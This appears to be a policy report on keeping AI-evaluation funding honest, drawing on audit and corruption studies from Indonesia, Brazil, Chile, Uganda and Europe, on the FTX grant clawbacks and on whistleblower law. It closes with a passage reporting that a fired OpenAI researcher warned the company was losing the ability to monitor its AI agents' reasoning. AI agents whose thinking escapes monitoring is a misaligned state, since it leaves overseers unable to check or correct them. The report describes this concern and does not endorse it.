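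Nearly all the missing money came from inflated quantities. Villages reported honest prices for sand and rocks but billed for more than they put in the road, probably because an outsider can check a price with one phone call. Dishonest evaluators will probably do something similar, padding the number of days or test runs rather than the day rate, because buyers can easily compare day rates.

The certainty of an audit also made relatives of village officials about 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and relatives of the project's head about 14 points more likely. On average, 30% of households had such work. Officials may have switched to favouritism in hiring because the auditors didn't check who got the jobs, or they may have hired people they trusted to do the job well. Olken leans towards favouritism, partly because officials' relatives tended to get the better-paid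 skilled jobs, but calls the evidence suggestive. A fund that starts checking invoices should also check whom its evaluators hire and which subcontractors they use.

### Letting the villagers check

Olken also tested a cheaper method, having villagers do the checking. Project teams already had to explain their spending at public meetings, but few ordinary villagers came, because in Java it is rude to attend uninvited and the village head decided whom to invite. In some villages, Olken's team handed out 300 or 500 invitations before each meeting. In others, it also handed out an anonymous comment form, and someone read out a summary of the replies.

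The invitations raised attendance by around 40%, but missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, which could be chance. Invitations cut missing wages by 14 to 22 points but did not reduce missing materials, which made up most of the cost. Workers seem to have come to the meetings to defend their own pay, while no one person lost much if the gravel was too thin. The comment forms reduced losses only when schools handed them out. When village officials were involved, more of the forms went to their supporters.

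*Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) reanalyses the experiment and is more positive about the meetings. It finds that inviting villagers to them substantially reduced missing spending where there was no audit. This effect disappeared where there was one, perhaps because villagers left the checking to the auditors.

The public's interest in an AI evaluation is much like the villagers' interest in gravel. Many people would suffer if a test were worthless, but few have a personal reason to spend time reading its logs. An evaluator's subcontractors will complain if they aren't paid, which protects their fees but not the quality of the tests.

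The main result, that a credible threat of an audit reduces padding, probably applies to AI evaluation too if the auditor measures the work itself. The auditor can use server logs and timesheets, in place of holes dug in the road, to confirm that tests took place, but not to judge whether they were the right tests.

### Why a certain audit wasn't a certain penalty

Even in villages that knew an audit was coming, about a fifth of the money was missing. To find out why, Olken read the auditors' reports. The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but most of the problems were procedural. In half the villages the daily spending ledger broke the rules, in 38% the team hadn't followed the procedure for choosing suppliers, and in 17% receipts were missing, which is suspicious but doesn't prove theft.

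Village officials were rarely prosecuted. The audits worked best where village heads faced re-election within two years, and Olken estimates that only about 6% of spending went missing in those villages. For those village heads, having an embarrassing report read out to voters was a punishment, even if the report never reached a prosecutor.

Villages whose records were one standard deviation tidier on the auditors' checklist had about 5.5 percentage points less money missing. A spending auditor can therefore reasonably use messy files to decide where to look first, as long as the audit goes on to check more than the files.

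### Brazil's audit lottery

Auditing everything is expensive, and Brazil has tried choosing what to audit by lottery. From 2003, the federal comptroller's office drew municipalities at public events held alongside the national lottery. By February 2015 it had audited 1,949 of them, some more than once. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spent a week or two in each place checking accounts, visiting building sites and confirming that services existed. The head office picked the projects at random, so the auditors couldn't spare a friend's project or go after an enemy's. They sent their findings to prosecutors, police and the local council, and the comptroller published them online.

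*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared municipalities that had been audited before with others that the audit lottery had picked for the first time. Both groups had faced the same odds of being drawn, so the comparison shows the effect of a past audit. The previously audited municipalities had about 8% fewer acts of corruption, such as fake receipts or rigged contracts, but no measurable reduction in mismanagement, such as badly completed forms or poorly stored food.

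An audit also raised the chance of later legal action, meaning a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction, by about 20%, though the absolute increase was small, at roughly half a percentage point. Avis and colleagues use a statistical model of mayors' behaviour to estimate that fear of legal consequences explains 72% of the fall in corruption, and voters' reactions much less. That split depends on the model's assumptions, and some of their simpler comparisons were too imprecise to rule out a larger role for elections.

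The 8% is probably an underestimate, since mayors also learned from each other. In places with a local AM radio station, each additional audited neighbouring municipality was associated with 7.5% less corruption. Avis and colleagues also describe an experiment in which the comptroller told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. The share of purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about a fifth.

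The Brazilian and Indonesian percentages measure different things. Olken estimated missing money under the threat of an audit, while the main Brazilian study counts irregularities some time after one. Neither study involved evaluators who might invent a scientific result. Still, a lottery would suit a pooled fund. A fund that signs 15 contracts a year could draw three for a full spending audit and tell every evaluator in advance that each contract has a one in five chance of being chosen. The draw should come after the evaluators have sent their final bills, so that nobody knows beforehand which contracts will be audited.

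### How audits in Chile discouraged competition

Audits can also make spending worse. Chile's comptroller scored public bodies partly by size and used secret cutoffs to help decide which to audit. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2024) used purchases from 2011 and 2012 to compare bodies just above a cutoff with very similar ones just below it. Those just above were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited.

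They also put about 7 to 9 percentage points less of their spending through open auctions, and correspondingly more through suppliers they had picked directly. The effect of an audit itself must be larger, because the cutoff determined whether an audit took place for only some of the bodies, but the data are too noisy to estimate how much larger. Purchases that officials labelled emergencies made up more than half of the shift. More contracts went to existing, small and local suppliers, and prices seem to have risen where the economists could compare them.

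This surprised the comptroller's leadership, since the government had been urging officials to use auctions. The explanation was in the audit protocol, which contained 53 possible checks aimed mainly at auctions and only four to seven for direct contracts. In 105 further contract audits recorded by the comptroller, auctions went through more than twice as many checks as comparable direct contracts and produced twice as many recorded infractions.

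Suppose a careful official has a 3% chance of slipping at each step that auditors check. With five checks, the chance that an auditor finds at least one slip is 1 − 0.97^5, or about 14%. With 53 checks, it is about 80%. Auditors wouldn't normally apply all 53, but even an honest official may start choosing suppliers directly, because that procedure has fewer checks and is safer for her career.

Some direct contracts are sensible, so they shouldn't be banned. Gerardino and colleagues suggest checking as many steps in direct contracts as in auctions, or spending more time on whether the official had a good reason to avoid an auction. The comptroller could also do more frequent audits of bodies that use many direct contracts, or be more lenient about small mistakes in a properly run auction.

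A checklist for auditing spending on AI evaluations could easily go wrong in the same way. Suppose one manager holds an open competition, publishes the scoring weights and keeps 1,500 test records, while another hurriedly hires a friend's firm on a two-page contract. The first manager has given the auditor far more to criticise, but the auditor should examine the second contract before worrying about missing initials on the first manager's scoring sheet. The auditor should ask the second manager when she learned of the deadline, whom else she approached and what the firm delivered.

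### When cheating stops paying

How often a fund has to catch cheats depends on what they lose when caught. Suppose an evaluator gains an amount *G* by billing for work that nobody did. With probability *p*, someone catches and penalises it, and it has to pay *m* times its gain. Its expected profit from cheating is

*G* − *p* × *m* × *G* = *G*(1 − *pm*)

This is above zero whenever *p* is below 1/*m*. If a cheat who is caught repays three times the gain, cheating loses money on average only when the chance of being caught and penalised exceeds one third.

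| Total repayment | Chance of a penalty above which cheating loses money |
|---|---|
| The gain only | Cheating never loses money on average |
| Twice the gain | 50% |
| Three times | 33% |
| Five times | 20% |
| Ten times | 10% |

The first row is a problem for private funds. The False Claims Act allows triple repayment for some false claims on US federal money, but American and English courts generally won't enforce a contract term that punishes a party out of proportion to the harm. A private fund may therefore be unable to demand three times the overcharge. If the fund can recover only the overcharge itself, an evaluator that gets caught is no worse off than if it had been honest, apart from any damage to its reputation.

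The *p* in the formula is also smaller than the chance of an audit. If a fund audits half its contracts, its auditor catches 60% of the false bills in them, and half of the bills caught lead to a penalty, then *p* is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 15%. Under Brazil's audit lottery, a mayor's chance of being audited during a four-year term was between 8.6% and 26.4%, depending on the state. At those odds, triple repayment alone wouldn't have made theft unprofitable, even if every audit of a thief had led to a penalty.

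Suppose an evaluator gains $1.2 million by billing for 400 days it didn't work, at $3,000 a day. If it has a 15% chance of being caught and must then repay triple the amount, the penalty costs it $540,000 on average, leaving it $660,000 ahead. To cancel the expected profit, the total penalty would have to be $8 million, about what METR spent in 2024. Many small evaluators would go bankrupt before paying that much, so raising the fine beyond what they can pay wouldn't deter them further.

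Raising the chance of a penalty is more practical. If the fund audits every contract, checks the bills against server logs and detects 80% of the false ones, *p* rises to 40% even if half of those cases still go unpunished, and the necessary penalty falls to $3 million. A private fund that recovers the $1.2 million then only has to make the evaluator lose another $1.8 million, for instance in profit from future contracts.

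The fund can also reopen old contracts after it finds one false bill. Suppose the chance of a penalty stays at 15% per contract, but the first penalty triggers triple repayment on every contract the evaluator padded. An evaluator that padded three contracts would have a 1 − 0.85^3, or 39%, chance of repaying triple on all three, so padding them would no longer be profitable on average, though padding a single contract still would be.

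This reasoning is too cynical because it assumes that people cheat whenever they expect to gain more than they lose. Formal sanctions were fairly rare in Chile, but 73% of the procurement officers who answered a survey by Gerardino and colleagues thought the overall consequences of an infraction were at least as bad as a 5% pay cut. They worried about their careers and reputations. Brazilian mayors also risked a ban from public office.

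Harsh penalties can also hurt innocent people, because auditors sometimes make false accusations. Since a model's answers vary from run to run, a fund should keep its heaviest penalties for things that chance can't explain, such as inventing test runs or billing for days that nobody worked.

### Punishing a firm in a small market

When only a few firms can do the work, a penalty that destroys one of them also hurts its customers. Accounting has had this problem since 2002, when Arthur Andersen collapsed.

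Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and audited Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding much of its debt. In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed Enron documents. The firm stopped auditing public companies that summer. Little of it remained by 2005, when the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the trial judge had instructed the jury incorrectly.

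Andersen's clients abandoned it, which suggests that losing its reputation can hurt an auditor more than a fine. But its fall left only four very large accounting firms. Scholl argues that governments have since avoided putting another out of business because they worry about having even fewer. KPMG's $50 million penalty over the stolen inspection lists fits that pattern, since the firm went on auditing.

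A penalty can be too small to matter much. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022 after its managers had misused billions of dollars of customers' money. Its auditor, Prager Metis, had stated in two reports that it followed professional auditing standards. The Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that this was false, that Prager Metis had not properly assessed whether it had the skills and staff for the job, and that it had missed the danger in FTX's ties to a hedge fund that FTX's chief executive controlled.

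Prager agreed to a $745,000 penalty without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the SEC (2024). The SEC based its charge on negligence and did not claim that the firm had helped FTX steal. The penalty was part of a $1.95 million settlement, the rest of which concerned a separate case about Prager's independence from other clients. Scholl calls the $745,000 insubstantial, and it was tiny compared with what investors and customers lost. But Prager also had to hire an outside consultant to review its procedures and accept limits on taking new audit clients, which may have cost it more than the fine.

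Firms usually fear being excluded from future contracts more than being fined. US federal agencies can bar a dishonest contractor from new government work, generally for up to three years. The ban is meant to protect the government, and an agency can make an exception for a compelling reason. Developers and donors don't have to follow the ban. Illinois's fines under SB 315 fall on developers, so they wouldn't directly punish a dishonest auditor.

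If three evaluators can test a model for dangerous biology and a fund bars one, it needs the second for the tests and the third for the back-check. It has no spare if either has a conflict of interest. The fund's managers will therefore be tempted to forgive a cheat, and the cheat can work that out in advance. The fund could make the threat more believable in several ways:

- It can bar the managers who signed the false bills, and let the rest of the staff carry on under someone else. Many of Andersen's people moved to other firms, so their skills weren't lost.
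- It can bar the evaluator from new contracts but let it finish current ones under an outside monitor, at the evaluator's expense.
- It can pay a newer evaluator to do small jobs every year, so that a replacement exists before anyone needs it.

### Inspecting the auditors

Regular inspection could catch bad work before a scandal exposes it, and the evidence from accounting is fairly encouraging. In a 2016 study, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. The American audit regulator, the PCAOB, could inspect only some of these auditors, because some countries refused to let it inspect firms on their territory. The auditors it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. These differences didn't exist before the inspections began. This is still weaker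 evidence than an experiment, because countries that admitted the inspectors may have differed from the others in other ways.

Inspection can also improve a market by driving out bad firms. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small auditors had stopped auditing public companies after the 2002 law that created the PCAOB, and that those who left tended to do poorer work than those who stayed. A market with hundreds of firms can absorb such losses, but in a field of a dozen AI evaluators, heavy inspection might drive out a good nonprofit that can't spare anyone to deal with the inspectors.

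An inspector of AI evaluators would do best to read a few complete files each year, from the test plan to the raw transcripts, and repeat some of the scoring. A pooled fund could write these inspections into its contracts without waiting for a new regulator. The fund would have to keep its choice of files secret until the evaluator had finished the work. Otherwise the evaluator could tidy up the selected files before the inspection, as KPMG did.

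### Getting misspent money back

A repayment clause lets a funder reclaim money that the recipient misspent or never used. The agreement should list the triggers, such as tests that nobody ran or spending outside the stated purpose. As with the final payment, someone who doesn't work for the developer should decide whether a trigger applies.

A fund can withhold money much more easily than it can recover money it has already paid. Suppose it agrees to pay an evaluator $1.35 million, including 480 days of staff time at $2,000 a day, and the timesheets show only 380 days. The evaluator has overcharged by $200,000. If the fund is still holding a final payment of $270,000, it can deduct the overcharge and pay the remaining $70,000. If it has already paid in full, it may have to sue the evaluator, a nonprofit that has spent the money on salaries. The legal fees could use up much of what the fund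 recovers.

### The FTX grants

AI safety groups have had to return large sums because of where the money came from. In 2022, before FTX collapsed, the FTX Foundation, a charity set up by the company's executives, gave money to AI safety research and related causes. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was later convicted of fraud. According to Fortune (2023), the court-supervised estate that collects the bankrupt company's assets alleged that the foundation got grants directly from bank accounts containing customers' funds. The estate's claims on the foundation's own grants didn't depend on the recipients having misspent them.

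American bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate recover some payments made before the failure. These include payments meant to cheat creditors, and payments the company made while insolvent without getting fair value in return. Lawyers call both "fraudulent transfers", even if the recipient was honest. Grantees are vulnerable to these claims because a donor normally gets nothing in return that it could sell to pay its debts.

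The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the organisation that METR grew out of, decided to return its $1.25 million grant from the foundation without waiting for a lawsuit. It believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whether or not it legally did. ARC's *Funding from FTX* explains that the choice was fairly easy because ARC hadn't spent most of the grant and had other supporters. ARC set the money aside and by 2024 had returned it, less legal and administrative costs. It acknowledged that the question was harder for groups that had already spent their grants.

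Effective Ventures, an umbrella organisation for effective altruism projects, repaid much more. *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* reports that the organisation's British and American arms together paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British arm paid about $4.2 million, leaving about $22.5 million for the American one.

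In the British case, the charity itself reported the problem on 19 November 2022, eight days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and the charity regulator opened an inquiry a month later. The trustees had ringfenced the £3.3 million and $300,000 of FTX money they still held. They also obtained a legal defence from the National Crime Agency, because handling money they suspected was criminal could have been an offence. Two trustees had ties to FTX's charitable work, one as chief executive of the foundation, and the other trustees kept them out of decisions about the bankruptcy.

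The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) concluded that the trustees had acted diligently and found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts of interest over the FTX funds. But it criticised the charity's controls. Staff hadn't always followed the financial policies as income grew, and until October 2022 trustees didn't have to declare potential conflicts when they joined the board. The inquiry took 17 months. The commission could demand documents from the trustees and third parties, but it took no part in negotiating the repayment.

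Other groups ended up in court proceedings. In October 2023 the FTX estate sought information about $6.5 million that had gone to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*. In May 2024 it sued the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs an online forum where people discuss AI risk. PacerMonitor's docket, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), lists the suit as a case to recover money, including fraudulent transfers. The filing does not establish how the groups used the money.

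The FTX estate filed over thirty recovery suits within a few days in November 2024, several of them against nonprofits and political committees, according to the newsletter writer Molly White. It probably rushed because the deadline for new claims fell that month. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a post on an effective altruism forum, says that grantees should be safe from new suits if the estate hadn't sued them by then and they hadn't agreed to extend the deadline.

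A spending audit of these charities wouldn't have prevented the losses, because the problem was in the donor's accounts. An evaluator can ask a large new donor where the money comes from, but FTX had audited accounts and would have had a convincing answer. Avoiding dependence on one donor and keeping a reserve would probably help more. ARC could return its grant without much trouble, but an evaluator that got 80% of its budget from one bad source and had already spent it might have had to close.

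## Publishing the spending and protecting people who report misuse

A spending auditor reviews a few contracts a year, usually after the money has been spent. Other people are better placed to notice a problem early, such as an evaluator that never received a promised payment, a competitor that could have done the work for half the price, or an employee who knows nobody ran the tests. They can help only if they know what the money was for and can report problems without losing their jobs.

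### The Ugandan school grants

In the early 1990s Uganda's central government gave primary schools a yearly grant for textbooks, chalk and other supplies. The money went through district offices, and official figures suggested that the programme worked well.

Reinikka and Svensson (2004), in *Local Capture*, measured how much of the government's funding reached schools. Surveyors visited 250 schools in 1996 and copied records of the cash and supplies each had received since 1991. The researchers valued the supplies at market prices, then divided each school's total by the amount the government had intended for it. The schools' records were fairly reliable, because parents provided most of the funding and wanted to see how it was spent. The district offices had no reliable records of what they had passed on to each school.

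On average, schools received only 13% of the grant, and most got nothing. Some of the rest was stolen, but Reinikka and Svensson think local officials spent much of it on political patronage, including allowances for councillors. Few parents or teachers knew the grant existed. Withholding teachers' salaries would have been riskier for officials, because teachers knew what they were owed, as the Indonesian road workers did.

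The government responded by publishing its monthly transfers to each district in newspapers. Surveyors returned in 2002, and Reinikka and Svensson report in *Fighting Corruption to Improve Schooling* that the average share reaching schools had risen from 24% in 1995 to 82% in 2001. About 30% of schools still received less than two thirds of their grant.

To test whether the newspapers had caused the change, Reinikka and Svensson compared schools by their distance from the nearest newspaper outlet. Head teachers closer to an outlet knew more about the grant, and their schools' share rose more.

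### Hubbard's objection

The campaign became a famous example of cheap and effective transparency. Hubbard (2007), in *Putting the Power of Transparency in Context*, accepts that information mattered but points out that Uganda changed several other things at about the same time:

- The government had been paying districts a lump sum that they didn't have to account for. It replaced this with separate grants for stated purposes, each paid into its own bank account.
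- It abolished compulsory school fees in 1997, which made the grant more important to schools and drew public attention to education funding.
- Foreign donors made their aid conditional on monitoring, and the education ministry audited the flow of money.

The average school improved by 58 percentage points, and schools with access to newspapers improved by 13.8 points more than schools without it. The campaign may also have helped schools without newspapers, because officials couldn't be sure which schools were informed. Reinikka and Svensson once estimated that the campaign explained nearly 75% of the improvement, but Svensson later told Hubbard that they had become less comfortable with the assumptions behind that figure.

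The percentages also don't show how much money was still going missing. Hubbard estimates that about 6 billion of 8 billion shillings failed to reach schools in 1995. In 2001, when the grant had grown to 38.9 billion shillings, about 7 billion went missing. After inflation, the loss had fallen by only 12%. A fast-growing fund for AI evaluations should therefore report its losses in dollars as well as percentages.

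Kuecken and Valfort (2015) reanalysed the data in *Fighting corruption does improve schooling* and confirmed that schools near newspapers gained more after the campaign, but not before it. The result held when they accounted for the abolition of fees, although it was only weakly significant in some versions of the analysis. They could not confirm the original claim that pupils learned more as a result. A grant to an evaluator can likewise reach the right place without achieving what the funder wanted.

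Uganda's method should work well against diversion between a donor and an evaluator. If an intermediary reports passing on $3 million but the evaluator received only $2 million, the evaluator has good reason to complain. The method would do little about an evaluator's inflated bill, because the evaluator gains from it and will keep quiet.

### What open contracting has changed

Open contracting means publishing information about public contracts in a form people can easily use. According to the Open Government Partnership's *State of the Evidence Open Contracting* (2022), governments publish less than 3% of their procurement spending openly. Where they have published more, the effects on competition, price and corruption have varied.

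By August 2016, Ukraine had moved all its public procurement to ProZorro, an online system where anyone can look up the bidders, the expected and final prices, and any complaints. *Examining the Impact of E-Procurement in Ukraine* (Kovalchuk, Kenny and Snyder, 2019) compares about 25,000 large competitive tenders under the old system with 52,000 under the new one, but has no measure of corruption. After controlling for the buyer and the type of goods, the study found that the number of bidders per tender hardly changed. Final prices were roughly 4 to 5 percentage points further below the buyer's estimate, but this effect was no longer statistically significant when contracts that cost more than the estimate were excluded.

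The study probably misses some of the benefit, because large competitive tenders were already fairly open. Ukraine also greatly increased the share of its spending that went through competition. But the reform combined publication with online auctions and new rules, so we can't tell from it what publication achieves by itself.

Claims about ProZorro's savings need particular care. EBRD's *The Impact of the Prozorro Procurement System on the Ukrainian Economy* credits the system with saving more than $8.7 billion, but Kyiv School of Economics' *The Prozorro Impact* (2022) noted that nobody had yet confirmed how much money it saved. Savings are usually calculated by subtracting the contract price from the buyer's own estimate, as Open Contracting Partnership's *Learning Insights* (2017) explains. A fund that estimates an evaluation will cost $2 million and pays $1.35 million can therefore announce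 a saving of 32.5%. If it had estimated $1.5 million, the same contract would show a saving of 10%.

Slovakia has published most government contracts in full since 2011. Contracts don't take effect until they are online, according to the Open Society Foundations. The central register cost only €20,000 to create. The Center for Global Development's *Learning from Slovakia's Experience of Contract Publication* (2015) cites an evaluation by the Slovak branch of Transparency International, a campaign group, which found that the share of tenders with a single bidder fell from over half in 2010 to a third in 2014, and the average number of bidders rose from 1.6 to 3.7. Publication also helped expose a purchase of CT scanners at double the normal price from a shell company linked to a senior politician.

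These are before-and-after figures from a group that supports transparency, and other changes may have contributed. Almost a fifth of the roughly 1,100 contracts the group checked in the register were incomplete, often because an appendix was missing, and officials had obtained more and more exceptions.

Two larger European studies help explain when publication works. *Lights on the shadows of public procurement* (Bauhr, Czibik and colleagues, 2020) examined more than 3.5 million contracts and found that transparency lowered the risk of corruption, mostly through information published before the award. Rival bidders can use that information to object while there is still time. The study measured risk by the share of tenders with only one bidder, which is a warning sign rather than proof of corruption. The effect was stronger in regions where more people said they would vote against a corrupt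 party, according to Open Contracting Partnership's *Greater transparency in calls for tenders could save Europe billions* (2017).

*The Impact of Open Data on Public Procurement* (Duguay, Rauter and Samuels, 2023) examines what happened when the European Union made its old contract notices easy to download. Officials became more likely to use open bidding, partly because journalists and campaigners were watching. An earlier version, which Sanchez-Graells summarises in *Interesting paper on effects of open procurement data on outcomes*, also found lower prices but worse performance, particularly on complex projects, with new suppliers, and where price alone decided the award.

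| | Competition | Price | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's large tenders | Little change in bidders per tender | Lower against estimates, but not reliably | Not measured |
| Slovakia's online contracts | More bidders, fewer single bids | No overall figure | Some cases exposed; no measured rate |
| EU contract data | More open bidding | Lower in the earlier version | No direct measure |
| 3.5 million European contracts | Fewer single bids | Not the subject | Lower risk, judged from single bids |

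The drop in performance is a serious concern for AI evaluation, because evaluations are complex and often need new suppliers. An official who knows that journalists will read the price may choose the cheapest evaluator, because the quality of the tests is much harder to see. A public record should therefore show what the evaluator delivered as well as what it cost.

### A model public record

Suppose a pooled fund had set aside $1.5 million for the invented $1.35 million evaluation from the discussion of payment, and the developer supplied only five of the six promised combinations of model version and safeguards. The fund's public record might look like this.

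| Field | Example entry | What the fund may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | Pooled fund, with each developer's contribution | Nothing |
| Recipient | Evaluator A, plus $200,000 for outside specialists | Specialists' names, if they face a security risk |
| Money | Promised $1.5 million; contracted $1.35 million; paid $1.25 million | Individual salaries |
| Selection | Random draw from three eligible evaluators, all named | Test methods described in their proposals |
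| Scope | Three model versions, with safeguards on and off; 480 staff days | Test questions; an unreleased model's name until release |
| In-kind support | Free model use worth $210,000 at list price; cost to the developer, $70,000 | Technical details of the access |
| Ties | One specialist owned shares in the developer and took no part | Her name and the size of her holding |
| Changes | Developer supplied five of six set-ups; fund held back $100,000 | A security reason for the refusal |
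| Checks | Second evaluator repeated 29 results; two need explaining | Weaknesses that the developer hasn't fixed |

The payer and the recipient should each publish their figures, so readers can compare them as the researchers did in Uganda. The fund should publish the scope and the selection rules before it chooses anyone. Open Contracting Partnership's *Case Study* of Slovakia notes that manipulation mostly took place before or after the award, for example when a buyer tailored the conditions to one bidder. The fund also needs to keep old versions of the record online, so readers can spot later changes to a contract.

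Publishing takes some work, even where the law requires it. In *Training for Bureaucrats Improves Transparency in Public Procurement among Ugandan District Governments*, Buntaine, Babago and colleagues (2023) found that training improved transparency in a study of procurement officials in 50 districts whose duties already included posting contracts online. A small fund could make one person responsible for publishing and, like Slovakia, withhold payment until the record is public. For an urgent evaluation, it could allow a first payment before publication and require the record within two weeks.

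### What to keep secret, and from whom

Some of this information would be dangerous or unfair to publish, such as test questions, unfixed weaknesses and details of how a company trains its models. That doesn't justify hiding who paid whom, how much, or how the payer chose the evaluator. The total price of a contract reveals very little about a model, even if a developer calls it commercially sensitive.

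Publishing detailed prices does risk raising them. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to encourage competition. Within a year, prices had risen by 15–20%, apparently because the few suppliers in each area could see and match one another's prices. AI evaluation also has few suppliers. A fund could reduce the risk by publishing each contract's total and releasing day rates only as an average, a year later.

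Some people still need to see the withheld fields. The fund's spending auditor should see every invoice, timesheet and declared tie. The second evaluator needs the test questions and transcripts, but not salaries. A government testing institute could see the security findings. Each can sign a confidentiality agreement, as long as it lets them report suspected fraud to the authorities.

For each exception to publication, the public record should give the reason, who approved it and when it ends. Exceptions without an end date tend to accumulate, as they did in Slovakia. Someone outside the developer should approve each exception, because a company can easily call an embarrassing fact a trade secret.

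### How people find out about fraud

The payer and the recipient choose what to enter in public records, so outsiders often need an insider to tell them that an entry is false.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. No single group exposed most of them. Of the cases revealed by someone other than the company's management, employees exposed 17%, the media 13%, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%.

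Rewards seem to have encouraged employees to expose fraud. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where they can often claim a reward because the government pays many of the bills, compared with 14% in other industries. Health-care fraud may also be easier for staff to spot, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or losing responsibilities after speaking up.

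The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members about frauds people commit against their own employers. Its 2024 report covers 1,921 cases, most of them much smaller than those in the study of large companies. Tips exposed 43% of the cases in the report, internal audits 14% and external audits 3%. About half of the tips came from employees, and almost a third from customers and suppliers. A fund should therefore open its reporting line to evaluators' subcontractors and the developer's engineers as well as its own staff.

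Both samples include only detected frauds, so they could easily exaggerate the value of tips. Suppose evaluators commit 60 billing frauds that colleagues can see and invent results in 40 other cases that only a repeat test would reveal. Colleagues report 20 of the billing frauds. Hardly anyone repeats tests, so only two of the 40 other cases are detected. In a survey of detected frauds, tips would account for 20 of 22, or 91%, and a reader might conclude that repeating tests is a waste of money.

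Dyck, Morse and Zingales later estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are normally detected. When Arthur Andersen collapsed, its clients had to find new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny. The economists compared how many frauds came to light at those companies and at others. Their estimate comes from large listed companies, and nobody has a similar one for AI evaluators.

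### Rewards under the False Claims Act

The US False Claims Act lets anyone with evidence of fraud against the federal government, including an employee or a competitor, sue on the government's behalf. The suit stays secret for at least 60 days while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take it over. The person who sued normally gets 15–25% of the money recovered if the department takes over the suit, and 25–30% if it doesn't.

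Under the False Claims Act, a defendant who loses owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. If an evaluator overcharged the federal testing body by $1.2 million, it could owe $3.6 million before penalties. An employee who reported it would receive between $540,000 and $900,000 if the government took the case. The act also protects employees from retaliation. Those fired for reporting misuse are entitled to reinstatement and double back pay.

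Duke University's $112.5 million settlement over falsified research data began with such a suit. Joseph Thomas, a former colleague of the technician, filed it in 2013 and received $33.75 million, or 30% of the settlement. The case took about six years, a long wait for a whistleblower without a job.

The Justice Department reported more than $2.9 billion in settlements and judgments under the False Claims Act in fiscal 2024, and a record of over $6.8 billion in fiscal 2025. Most of the money comes from health care cases. The totals include court judgments, so they can exceed what the government has collected. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that private suits under the act are unconstitutional, though other courts had upheld them.

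The act doesn't cover a developer's own budget, because an evaluator that cheats a private company hasn't claimed any public money. Most of the money described above, including donations to METR and the fees Anthropic pays Accenture, therefore seems to be outside the act. A cheated company can sue, but it may not want to if one of its managers steered the contract to the evaluator or if the weak evaluation suited it.

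The False Claims Act might cover a pooled AI evaluation fund if the federal government paid into it, though a court would have to look at the terms of the contribution. In *Wisconsin Bell v. United States ex rel. Heath* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a programme that helps schools pay for internet access. Telecommunications companies provide most of the money, and a private nonprofit runs the fund. The court held that the act could apply because the government had also transferred more than $100 million into the fund.

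A private fund can offer its own reward by contract. If it paid 15% of whatever it recovered, exposing the $1.2 million overcharge would earn someone up to $180,000. The fund should pay only after an auditor has confirmed the report, because rewards also attract weak accusations, and a false one could ruin a small evaluator.

### What the AI laws protect

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was one of the first laws to protect whistleblowers at AI developers specifically. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the state's frontier AI law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large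 developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

Misuse of money is on neither list. Suppose a safety researcher finds that her employer paid $1 million to a director's friend for a worthless evaluation. SB 53 would probably protect her if the company then made false statements about its management of catastrophic risk, which the law prohibits, but probably not if the company wasted the money and kept quiet. SB 53 wouldn't cover an accountant who noticed the same payment, because assessing safety risks isn't part of his job.

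California's general whistleblower law fills some of the gap. It protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of state or federal law to a government agency, or to a manager or colleague who can investigate. This would cover reports of false invoices and bribes, but not normally reports of lawful favouritism or an absurdly high price.

New York's general law is broader in one respect because it protects independent contractors, who could include some evaluators. The European Union's whistleblower directive covers contractors too. It applies to reports about public procurement, the EU's own money and, since August 2026, breaches of the EU's AI Act. Someone who reported misuse of METR's contract with the European AI Office could therefore have more protection than someone who reported misuse of a private donation.

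Neither California law lists outside evaluators among the people to whom an employee can safely report. METR, for example, isn't a government agency or an employee's manager. An engineer who tells METR that a developer has hidden test results may be doing what embedded evaluation requires and still have to rely on the developer's goodwill for protection from retaliation.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

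OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that they allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it fired him over how he communicated with METR. He said that he received no details and nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

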